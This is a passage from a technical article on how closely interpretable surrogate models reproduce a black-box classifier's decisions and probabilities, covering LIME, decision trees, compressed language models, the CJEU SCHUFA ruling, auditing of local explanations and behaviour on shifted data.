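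Sokol and Flach instead fit one regression tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. For an image, the tree splits on whether particular patches are visible. Each leaf holds an estimated probability for every class being explained, so a reader can see which class is most probable there and by how much. The algorithm adds splits until the loss falls below a limit the user sets. This loss is the squared error between the tree's probabilities and the black box's, weighted as in LIME and summed over the classes. With several classes, the sum is halved to keep the loss between 0 and 1.

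The table shows the average loss for the black box's top three classes. The middle column is for trees at 66% of their maximum depth.

| Data | LIME | Tree, 66% depth | Tree, no depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | .027 | .005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | .069 | .022 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | .024 | .005 | 0 |
| Wine (table) | .032 | .009 | .008 |
| Forest cover (table) | .062 | .007 | .007 |

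The zeros follow from the construction, because a complete tree has one leaf for each of the 2⁸ = 256 versions of an eight-patch image and so stores all of the black box's answers. The shallower trees are more interesting, although they are less compact than they sound. A tree five levels deep can hold up to 96 probabilities, three in each of 32 leaves, while three LIME models over eight patches have 24 weights.

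Complete trees cannot reach zero loss on tables because their yes/no features are coarse. A feature may record only whether a value falls in the same quarter of the data as the original value, so many different inputs share a leaf. A variant that overwrites each leaf with the black box's probabilities for one representative input fails on tables for the same reason. On images, this variant makes the rules and counterfactuals read from the tree exact, but on the two tables its loss was .58 and .35, far worse than LIME's.

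These scores measure probabilities, and the paper's own example shows that a tree can match a neural network's decision while getting the probability badly wrong. In a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, a tree with two levels of splits gave golden retriever a slight lead over Labrador when the ball was hidden. The network gave golden retriever 97% when only the ball was hidden. The probabilities differ because the tree's leaf also averages over versions of the photograph with other patches hidden.

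In a pilot study, eight participants judged how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence in another. They answered 25% more of the questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. But they found it difficult or very difficult to extract explanations from the tree by hand, and found LIME easy or very easy to use.

The bound for two classes extends to any number of them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves it using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. With two classes, this is just |p − q|. For the winner to change from class i to class j, the second model must lower i, raise j, or both, by enough to close the gap between them. Neither change can exceed the total variation, so the gap between the first model's top two classes can be at most twice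 that. It follows that for any h > 0,

disagreement rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × TV / h,

where TV is the average total variation and F(h) is the share of inputs on which the first model's top two classes are less than h apart. As before, small differences in probability guarantee the same decisions only where the black box has a clear favourite.

### Measurements on compressed language models

Compressed language models provide plenty of data on how the two kinds of fidelity are related in practice. Engineers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization) or by removing some of its weights or layers. The compressed model is supposed to behave like the original, so researchers can compare the two as they would compare a surrogate with a black box.

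Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. They counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and computed the KL divergence between the output probabilities of each quantized model and its original. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, flips and KL divergence had a Spearman correlation of .981, where 1 would mean that they rank the quantized models identically.

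A 4-bit copy of the largest Llama 2 model lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU, but 8.1% of its answers changed. (The flip count is lower, at 5.7%, because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.) The original model's margin, the gap in probability between its top two options, explains much of this pattern. The margin averaged .76 on questions the model got right and .43 on those it got wrong, and compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Enough wrong answers became right to nearly offset the right answers that became wrong.

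A rank correlation does not show how many decisions a given KL divergence will change. Felicio measured that number on 802 compressed or deliberately perturbed copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text. Felicio gave each copy the same text as its original and counted a flip at each position where the two ranked different tokens (words or pieces of words) first.

For a given model and text collection, flips grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence. A small change in probabilities produces flips in proportion to its size, but KL in proportion to the square of its size. Halving KL therefore removes only about 30% of the flips. Felicio found this pattern when comparing ordinary quantization with a method that prepares the model for quantization during training. The second method's KL was 29% to 57% of the first's, while its flip rate was 55% to 77% of the first's.

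The square-root rule does not carry over from one text to another. The number of flips for a given square root of KL varied about fourfold across models and texts, mainly because KL is averaged over tokens before the root is taken. Suppose one text has a KL of .01 on each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 on one token and 0 on the other 99. Both average .01, but applying the rule to each token separately predicts ten times as many flips in the first text. Mathematics problems resemble the second text, since the models are nearly certain of most tokens.

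This matters when people compare figures from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Within one model and text collection, KL ranked the wrong copy as more faithful in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and collections, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs wrongly, and total variation ranked 1.3% wrongly.

Total variation was close to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between .89 and 1.29. The median copy had only 16% of the flips that the bound allows. Felicio explains the ratio by showing that compression disturbs a model's outputs much like random noise, which is not concentrated on inputs where the decision is close.

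We have no reason to expect a readable surrogate's errors to resemble random noise. At a threshold of .5, surrogate A has about 19 flips per unit of total variation (.30/.016) and B has none. The ratio averaged over all thresholds is exactly 1 for both, by the identity above, but a bank uses only one threshold. Felicio advises counting flips directly whenever both models can be run on the task, and inferring decisions from a probability score is even less justified for surrogates.

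## Whether the explanation should copy decisions or probabilities

A surrogate short enough to read usually can't copy a complicated black box perfectly, so its designer has to decide which errors matter. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue that an explanation should depend only on the classifier's decision boundary and ignore its probabilities.

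### Uncalibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the applicants it gives a .8 chance of repaying do repay. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that developers usually train classifiers to get the class right, so the probabilities are often uncalibrated and hard to interpret. If a bank's model gives a .95 chance to a group of applicants and only 80% of them repay, a surrogate that reproduces the .95 also overstates their chance of repaying.

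Recalibration may resolve this complaint. A developer who knows how past cases turned out can fit a curve that converts .95 to .80 and apply the same curve to the surrogate's output. If the curve always rises, it keeps the applicants in the same order, and the decisions stay the same as long as the developer also converts the threshold. If the threshold stays at .5 and the curve lowers .55 to .48, recalibration turns some approvals into refusals. Outside auditors often can't recalibrate, because they don't know the outcomes.

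Another, more basic reply is that a surrogate is supposed to describe the black box, and overconfidence is part of how the black box behaves. An auditor may want to detect this overconfidence, but can't do so from a surrogate that copies only decisions.

### Who is affected by a probability

Vlassopoulos and colleagues write that someone refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut their estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would care what would have changed the bank's decision.

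The example works because the change is so small. A change from .62 to .51 might also leave the refusal in place, but the applicant would want to know about it, because a small further change would then reverse the decision. In the earlier loan example, the bank refuses both applicant 8, at .45, and applicant 10, at .10, and an explanation of the decision alone does not distinguish between them.

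Probabilities can also affect people directly when one company calculates them and another acts on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

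The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed with that last point in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability. To establish the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. People subject to automated decisions also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court was concerned that, under a narrower reading, OQ could not get this information from anyone,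 because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would generally not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

A surrogate that copied one bank's approvals and refusals would explain a SCHUFA score poorly, because other banks may use different thresholds. But the judgment gives only limited support to copying probabilities. The legal forum Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about what banks do with it. The score mattered because it largely determined whether people got loans, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues focus on decisions for a similar reason. The Court did not say how closely an explanation must reproduce a score.

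### Several parts of the boundary at once

Vlassopoulos and colleagues finally argue, following Laugel and colleagues, that a probability may average the influence of several nearby parts of the boundary. Suppose an applicant would get a loan by earning £10,000 more or by owing £10,000 less, but not by doing half of each. Both changes raise the probability, so a weighted sum fitted to the probabilities gives weight to both. If the sum reaches the threshold for each full change, it must also reach it for half of each, because a linear function's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. The surrogate then predicts approval for the applicant who makes half of each change, although the bank would refuse the loan.

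Their method avoids this by finding the nearest point on the boundary and fitting a linear classifier to the black box's decisions around it. The improvement comes mostly from where the method samples. A linear surrogate fitted to decisions over the whole area would have the same error, while a tree fitted to probabilities could represent both routes. Because the method concentrates on the nearest part of the boundary, the applicant learns of only one route.

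### Explaining the decision function exactly

Older research takes the focus on decisions further. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) studied classifiers that calculate a class's probability from a network of dependencies between variables and compare it with a threshold. They asked when two such networks make the same decision on every input, and how much a network's probabilities can change before any decision changes.

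Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, explain a classifier by converting it into a diagram of questions about the features that leads to the same decision for every input. From the diagram they derive what later authors call sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any fact is dropped.

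Their example is a university that admits applicants with a probability of .50 or more. The university considers whether they have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have a good grade average. The table shows six of the 16 possible applicants.

| Applicant has | Probability | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .0002 | refuse | five different pairs of missing features |
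| First application, exam | .0060 | refuse | no experience and poor grades |
| Grades | .0426 | refuse | no experience and not a first application; no experience and failed exam |
| First application, grades | .2933 | refuse | no experience and failed exam |
| Experience, first application, exam | .5642 | admit | these three together |
| All four | .9971 | admit | experience and grades; experience, first application and exam; first application, exam and grades |

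Each reason holds without exception. This university refuses everyone who has no work experience and failed the exam. LIME's weights carry no such guarantee.

Sufficient reasons are worse at separating near misses from clear refusals. Counting them does not reliably show how close an applicant came to approval. The applicant at .2933 has only one reason for refusal, but so does the applicant at .0060, while the applicants at .0426 and .0002 have two and five.

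Changing the threshold can also change the reasons. Any threshold above .2933 and up to .5642 gives the same 16 decisions, and therefore the same reasons. If the university raises the threshold to .60, it refuses the applicant whose probability is .5642, and poor grades alone become a sufficient reason for refusal. The strongest applicant loses one of three reasons for admission, although that applicant's probability is still .9971.

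Shih and colleagues prove that exact conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest kind, so no known method is fast in every case. They converted a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes into a diagram of 630 nodes. But the explanations were not short. One Republican's classification had 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest of them listed nine votes.

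The conversion also requires access to the classifier's internals. *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) extends the approach to counterfactuals and identifies the conversion and its scaling to many features as the main problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* covers a related option for ensembles of decision trees, which is to use a single tree that reproduces the ensemble exactly.

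### Black boxes that return only decisions

Some black boxes return only a decision, so a surrogate has no probabilities to copy. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (2021) presents a way to construct substitutes from each sample's distance to the boundary with every other class. The method gives another class a lower score when its boundary is farther away, and it gives the predicted class a higher score when the total distance is greater.

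These substitutes can distinguish close cases from clear ones, but they may be far from the black box's real probabilities. Two black boxes with very different probabilities can make the same decision on every input, and no number of queries that return only decisions can distinguish them.

### The dispute between LEAF and REVEL

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the boundary when scoring explanations. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) presents LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating local linear explanations such as those of LIME and SHAP. SHAP divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the features. LEAF measures local fidelity with the F1 score, comparing the classes that the surrogate and the black box give to artificial neighbours of the input.

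Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object that F1 penalises a surrogate for giving .49 where the black box gives .51, even though the two probabilities are nearly equal. They also object that F1 depends on a chosen threshold and that the classes are unbalanced, because most neighbours belong to the same class as the original input. REVEL instead takes the average distance between the two models' probabilities, divides it by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from 1.

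With two classes, REVEL's score is one minus the mean absolute error, which equals the decision agreement averaged over all thresholds. It therefore suits a user with no particular threshold in mind. But if a bank refuses at .49 and approves at .51, an explanation that gives .51 where the model gives .49 reverses the decision, and REVEL counts this as an error of only .02.

Unbalanced classes are a problem for REVEL too. Suppose the black box gives .9 to 95 neighbours and .3 to the other five. A surrogate that gives .9 to all 100 contains no information about what would change the decision, but it scores .97. Its F1 for the larger class is also .97, while its Cohen's kappa is 0.

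LEAF also measures prescriptivity, which tests an explanation as advice. It finds the smallest change to the input that should bring the probability to .5 according to the surrogate, makes that change, and checks how far the black box's probability is from .5. In one example, changing three features of a fictional heart patient, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowered the black box's predicted risk from .81 to about .49, which gives a prescriptivity of about .98. A result of .51 would give the same score, although the model would still classify the patient as at risk. Prescriptivity therefore ignores a difference that LEAF's other measure counts, even though the patient would probably care about it most when using the explanation as advice.

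Good fidelity around an input does not guarantee good advice. When Amparore and colleagues explained one prediction about caffeine use, LIME had a local fidelity of .762 and SHAP .375, but SHAP scored better on prescriptivity. Sevillano-García and colleagues found a similar conflict when they used LIME on images. Dividing the images into more patches improved fidelity near the original image but worsened it at the point where the surrogate's predicted class changed. Anyone who uses an explanation as advice should therefore test the advice itself. Sevillano-García and colleagues compared REVEL with LEAF only in theory, so their experiments don't show which framework picks better explanations.

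### Training on decisions, probabilities or log-odds

The designer must also choose whether to train the explanation on the classifier's decisions, which researchers call hard labels, or on its probabilities, called soft labels. The admissions classifier has only 16 possible applicants, few enough to compare the two targets on all of them. The table below shows the results of fitting a weighted sum of the four features to these applicants by least squares, changing only the target.

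| Target | Experience | First application | Exam | Grades | Decisions matched | Mean absolute error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (1 or 0) | .50 | .25 | .25 | .50 | 16/16 | .14 |
| Probabilities | .47 | .19 | .11 | .50 | 16/16 | .13 |
| Log-odds | 5.38 | 2.23 | 1.33 | 5.57 | 16/16 | 0 |

All three surrogates make every decision correctly. The one fitted to decisions reduces to a scorecard that gives two points each for experience and grades, gives one each for a first application and the exam, and admits applicants at four points.

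That scorecard gives equal weight to a first application and a passed exam. At a threshold of .50 this is right, because swapping the two never changes a decision. But the classifier's log-odds rise 1.7 times as much for a first application as for the exam, and a surrogate fitted to decisions does not show this difference. If the university lowered its threshold to .20, then among applicants with good grades and no work experience, it would admit a first-time applicant who had failed the exam (.2933) but still refuse a repeat applicant who had passed it (.1438).

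Fitting to probabilities barely reduces the error in the probabilities, and increases it if predictions below 0 and above 1 are cut off. A weighted sum fits probabilities poorly because they level off near 0 and 1, but it fits this classifier's log-odds perfectly because they are a weighted sum. Five well-chosen queries would be enough to find the four weights and the constant. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) uses the same principle on a larger scale, recovering students directly from the log-odds of logistic regression teachers with 1,600 inputs.

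Rescaling the log-odds changes no decision at a threshold of .5, so the decisions can't determine the scale of the weights. This is a problem for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. When a weighted sum can separate the two decisions perfectly, as it can in the admissions example, the fitted weights grow without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The surrogate would still match all 16 decisions, but its mean absolute error would approach .116. A penalty on large weights stops the growth, but then how close the surrogate's probabilities are to 0 or 1 depends on the size of the penalty.

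For a coarse tree, it may hardly matter whether the tree is fitted to decisions or probabilities. A tree that splits the applicants by experience and grades has four leaves, with values of 0, .25, .25 and 1 when fitted to decisions, and .00, .24, .27 and .97 when fitted to probabilities. Both versions match 14 of the 16 decisions, and their mean absolute errors are .095 and .094. Averaging the decisions within each leaf recovers most of the information lost by using hard labels.

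Few of the larger experiments with readable student models compare training on a teacher's decisions with training on its probabilities. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019), for example, compares trees trained on a teacher's probabilities with trees trained on the data's own labels, and reports better performance with the probabilities. To avoid overconfident soft labels, the method averages predictions from repeated cross-validation, which may help accuracy but produces labels that don't describe any single black box.

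Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained small networks of logic gates, whose rules people can trace, on 20 data sets. They compared ordinary training on the true labels with four methods that also used a neural network's probabilities. On liver disease data, the best of the four raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, from 59.38% to 74.93%. On stroke data, all four lowered it. Choosing the best of the four for each data set overstates the benefit, though. Each method improved accuracy on only 9 to 11 of the 20 data sets.

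These results are also about accuracy, not fidelity. On three data sets, Suh and Jha's best student was more accurate than its teacher, so it must have disagreed with the teacher on some inputs. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) derives conditions under which a student trained only on its teacher's decisions gets every training example right. Such a student disagrees with its teacher on any training example the teacher got wrong. A better test for surrogates would train one copy of a readable model on a black box's decisions and another on its probabilities, then measure how closely each copy matches the black box on both.

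### Choosing a target for a purpose

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result in future.

To contest a decision, a person needs an explanation that is correct about that decision at the threshold actually used. Sufficient reasons are well suited to this purpose. The applicant refused with a probability of .2933 had one sufficient reason for refusal, the combination of no experience and a failed exam. If the exam record is wrong, correcting it raises the probability to .6105 and reverses the decision. For the applicant with a probability of .0002, the same correction would leave other sufficient reasons for refusal in place.

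Someone who wants a better result in future also needs to know the margin. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with £45,000. If £45,000 only just reaches the threshold, a slightly stricter bank would still refuse. Their formal definition of a counterfactual refers to a score, so a person can also ask what would have brought the score comfortably above the threshold. Suh and Jha's logic network for hepatitis C is a readable model that displays the margin. It counts the paths that a patient's values trigger for each class, and it classifies one patient as diseased by eight paths to seven. A list of the conditions for disease would not show how close the result was.

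Probabilities or log-odds are a better target than decisions for auditing a score that several lenders use. The auditor can't know every lender's threshold, and a surrogate that matches decisions at one threshold may hide which features count in an applicant's favor at another, as the admissions scorecard does.

Probabilities or log-odds are usually better for debugging too. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly to help people find out why a classifier should not be trusted and improve it. Suppose a classifier recognises horses partly by a photographer's watermark, and hiding the watermark lowers the probability of "horse" from .99 to .80. A surrogate fitted to probabilities gives the watermark a positive weight. But if the classifier still labels every altered version of the photograph "horse", a surrogate fitted to decisions gives every patch a weight of zero, because the labels are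 all the same.

Sampling at the boundary is one way around this, because even a small effect reverses some decisions there. Vlassopoulos and colleagues used it to show that blurriness and open mouths improperly affected a classifier of celebrity photographs. But when a classifier is 99% sure of an image, the nearest point on the boundary may be a very different picture, and the features that matter there may not be the ones that led to the original prediction.

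## Which inputs the two models are compared on

In the loan example, surrogate A matches the bank on seven of the ten applicants. Over applicants 1 to 5 its agreement is 100%, and over applicants 6 to 8 it is zero. The models are the same in each case and only the inputs differ. An agreement rate therefore always belongs to some source of inputs, which we can call Q:

agreement over Q = the probability that f(x) = g(x) when x comes from Q.

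Q can be as narrow as a cloud of artificial neighbours around one applicant or as wide as every input the black box accepts.

### Artificial neighbours of one input

Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least £30,000, and an applicant who earns £50,000 asks why the bank approved the loan. An explanation method generates neighbours with incomes spread evenly from £45,000 to £55,000 and obtains the bank's decision on each. The bank approves them all. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the bank on 100% of these neighbours, although it doesn't explain the approval. A surrogate that approves only people who earn less than £60,000 also scores 100%, although it wrongly treats a higher income as a reason for rejection.

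| Neighbours' incomes | Approve everyone | Approve below £60,000 | Approve from £30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £45,000 to £55,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| £20,000 to £80,000 | 83% | 50% | 100% |

Cohen's kappa is undefined in the narrow neighbourhood because observed and chance agreement are both 1 for the constant surrogate, so the formula gives 0/0.

A wider neighbourhood reaches the boundary, but a simple surrogate may then fit badly. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates at a range of radii and comparing them. In a toy problem, they trained 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a different draw of 200 neighbours. As the radius grew, the surrogates tended to agree less with the original model and differed slightly more from one another. LORE avoids one-sided neighbourhoods by generating half its neighbours on each side of the boundary. Its agreement rate is therefore measured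 on an even mix of approvals and refusals, which may be far from the mix among people who resemble the applicant.

### Neighbours at the nearest boundary

Another solution is to move the sample. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) starts from a problem with LIME. For tabular data, LIME draws its sample from the whole range of the data, wherever the input lies, and gives points near the input more weight. On a classifier of points in two interlocking crescents, LIME produced nearly parallel boundaries for three inputs in quite different places. The surrogates followed the overall shape of the black box's boundary and matched the black box worse close to the input than over a wide area.

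Their alternative generates points in a growing sphere around the input until the black box gives one of them a different decision than it gave the input. It then draws the surrogate's training sample uniformly from a ball around that point, so that the sample includes points with each decision.

To make the comparison fair, every surrogate was tested in a small ball around the original input, with a radius of 5% of the distance from that input to the farthest data point. The score was AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random neighbour from the positive class above a random one from the negative class. The black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

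| Data | LIME | LIME with tuned weighting | Sample at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .86 | .87 | .96 |
| Credit default | .67 | .70 | .85 |
| News popularity | .64 | .67 | .79 |
| Tennis matches | .85 | .83 | .98 |

Tuning how sharply LIME favours nearby points recovered little of the difference, so where the points are sampled seems to matter more than how they are weighted. AUC depends only on how the surrogate ranks the points, so a score of .98 does not mean that 98% of decisions match. AUC is also undefined when the ball contains only one class, and Laugel and colleagues warn that a test radius can be too small to reach the boundary.

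For the applicant who earns £50,000, the nearest decision boundary is at £30,000. A surrogate trained around that boundary recovers the rule, but it describes how the model treats people who earn about £20,000 less than the applicant. Some methods search for the boundary in a latent space rather than the input space, where the points between the applicant and the boundary are more likely to resemble real inputs.

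### Checking someone else's local explanations

People who receive explanations from a company often cannot query its model on neighbouring inputs themselves. They have only the decisions and explanations the company gives out, and the company may prefer explanations that make it look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many of these decisions and explanations an auditor would need.

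They treat a local explanation of an input x as a pair, a region R around x and a simple classifier g that stands in for the black box f inside R. Their measure of local disagreement uses real inputs:

local loss at x = the probability that g(x′) ≠ f(x′), for an x′ from the population that falls in R.

If R contains only x itself, a constant classifier has a local loss of zero, which is the one-sided neighbourhood at its most extreme.

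Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg choose a limit γ and define the explainability loss as the share of people whose local loss is at least γ. They do this because an average would hide how the local losses are spread. An average of 2% could come from a loss of 2% for everyone, or from a loss of 20% for a tenth of people and none for the rest. With γ = 10%, the explainability loss is 0% in the first case and 10% in the second.

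The auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each. To test one person's explanation, the auditor needs others from the sample who fall in the same region. If the region holds a share λ of the population, a sample of n people contains only about λn from that region. The paper defines locality as the smallest such share over all the explanations.

Let ε₁ be the tolerated relative error in γ, ε₂ the tolerated error in the estimated share of people, and ε the larger of the two. The lower bound holds when both tolerances are below 1/48 and γ is below 1/3. For any auditing procedure, there is then a classifier and a set of explanations on which the procedure fails at least a third of the time if

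n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so the number of people needed grows roughly as 1/λ. The proof uses classifiers whose explainability losses differ slightly. When too few people fall in each region, their decisions carry no information about which kind of classifier produced them.

An auditor also cannot do much better than this growth with 1/λ. A procedure that uses half the sample to test the explanations given to the other half succeeds with, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) people.

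The size of the regions therefore matters, and with many features they can be tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. For a point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation over a ball is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all data. That limit is one input in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20. Real data may allow larger regions. Anchors, a method that explains a decision by a rule and looks for the widest region in which the rule holds, can produce explanations for small tables that an auditor can check.

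The bound applies to auditors who cannot choose their inputs. An auditor who can query the black box freely can test as many artificial neighbours as needed in any stated region, though these may not resemble the people who actually fall in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, in high dimensions, groups of users cannot verify such explanations and only an auditor with more access to the model could. They also stress that a low local loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

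### Held-out data

Global surrogates are usually tested on data that neither model was trained on, drawn from the same population as the training data. Craven and Shavlik's 94.1% agreement rate for heart disease was measured this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* uses the term "empirical surrogates" for models that have to agree with the black box only on a finite set of inputs.

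Held-out data weight inputs by how common they are, so they are suitable for estimating how often the surrogate will disagree with the original model in ordinary use. They provide little information about rare inputs. Even if the two models agree on all 1,000 held-out inputs, the true disagreement rate could still be about 0.3%, and those disagreements may all lie in one small region of the input space. This would become a problem if the surrogate were later used on a population in which inputs from that region are more common.

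### Unfamiliar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how changing the data affects agreement. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on sentences made of 20 kinds of bracket, correctly matched and nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. It does this by attention, in which each position in the sentence has two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match its query.

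Researchers who study such networks often simplify the keys and queries, then interpret the simplified network as if it were the original. Friedman and colleagues did this with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. They computed the directions from 1,000 training sentences and kept only the first few. The simplified network is the surrogate here, and their "same prediction" score is decision agreement.

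On new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the simplified network needed only four dimensions to agree with the original nearly 100% of the time. On sentences with new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often gave different answers. It also differed from the original on sentences nested deeper than any in training, where the original was about 75% accurate. With eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The reduced keys seem to retain coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is enough for easy sentences.

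Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the single best-matching position, erred in the opposite direction. It agreed closely with the original on both familiar and new patterns, but less closely on deeper sentences, another kind of unfamiliar data. There it was slightly more accurate than the original, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and, among the characters the original network predicted correctly, counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen. The worst result was for a head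 that seems to copy words from earlier in the function. When its keys and queries were cut from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference to agreement, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket. Unfamiliar data therefore do not always reduce agreement. These were small models with one part simplified at a time, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects. A decision tree fitted from outside shares none of the network's internal components, and there is little reason to expect it to agree with the network better on unfamiliar data than these simplified models do.

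### A theorem about shifted data

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a change in the data can expose any explanation that is systematically wrong somewhere. Li compares an "explanation-induced model" with a ground-truth model by their average loss, a measure of prediction error that runs from 0 to some maximum B. Suppose that over the original population P the two averages differ by at most ε₀, but that in some region A the explanation's loss is higher by at least δ on average. Now build a new population by drawing from A with probability s and from P otherwise. In the new population,

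loss of the explanation − loss of the true model ≥ sδ − ε₀,

while the true model's own loss changes by at most sB.

The proof uses the fact that the average loss over a mixture is the weighted average of the losses on its parts. The explanation's average excess loss is at least −ε₀ on inputs from P, which have probability 1 − s, and at least δ on inputs from A, which have probability s. The average excess over the mixture is therefore at least sδ − (1 − s)ε₀, which is no less than sδ − ε₀. Setting s = (Δ + ε₀)/δ makes the excess at least Δ, which is possible as long as Δ is no more than δ − ε₀.

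The theorem is about errors in predicting true outcomes, but a simpler version of its argument applies to decision agreement. Let r be the surrogate's disagreement rate over P, and let A be the set of inputs on which it disagrees with the black box. If inputs from A replace a share s of the population, the disagreement rate becomes exactly (1 − s)r + s. Any surrogate that sometimes disagrees with the black box is vulnerable to this change. For example, if r is 2% and s is 10%, disagreement rises to 11.8%.

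This proves that a damaging shift exists but doesn't show that one is likely. Li describes the shift as modest because only a share s of the population changes, but in the example the inputs in A become six times as common. If A originally held one input in a million, replacing the same share of the population would make those inputs about 100,000 times as common. A population that changes for unrelated reasons may never move towards A. The code experiment is better evidence of practical risk, since nobody chose PHP to make the simplified networks fail.

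### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

It would help to know how a black box will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, the valid strings were properly nested and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify these strings correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

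The next test used strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as networks that only count brackets would, and another rejected most of them. A small third group judged the strings by the first bracket alone, though it had not followed that rule on familiar strings.

A surrogate that counts brackets agrees with each of the 270 networks on at least 99% of familiar strings, because it labels all of those strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, it almost never agrees with a network that checks nesting. More held-out data of the familiar kind would not reveal this difference between the surrogate and the network.

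Some networks had attention heads that, on familiar strings, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. These networks were more likely than the others to check nesting on unfamiliar strings. A similar pattern appeared in 79 networks trained to turn English statements into questions.

An attention head could predict which rule a network follows without helping to carry it out. When Li and colleagues made attention uniform, networks with one type of predictive head got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but networks with another type got better. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (.24). These experiments required hundreds of networks, access to their internals and a task with known candidate rules, none of which is usually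 available to someone auditing a single commercial black box.

### Every possible input

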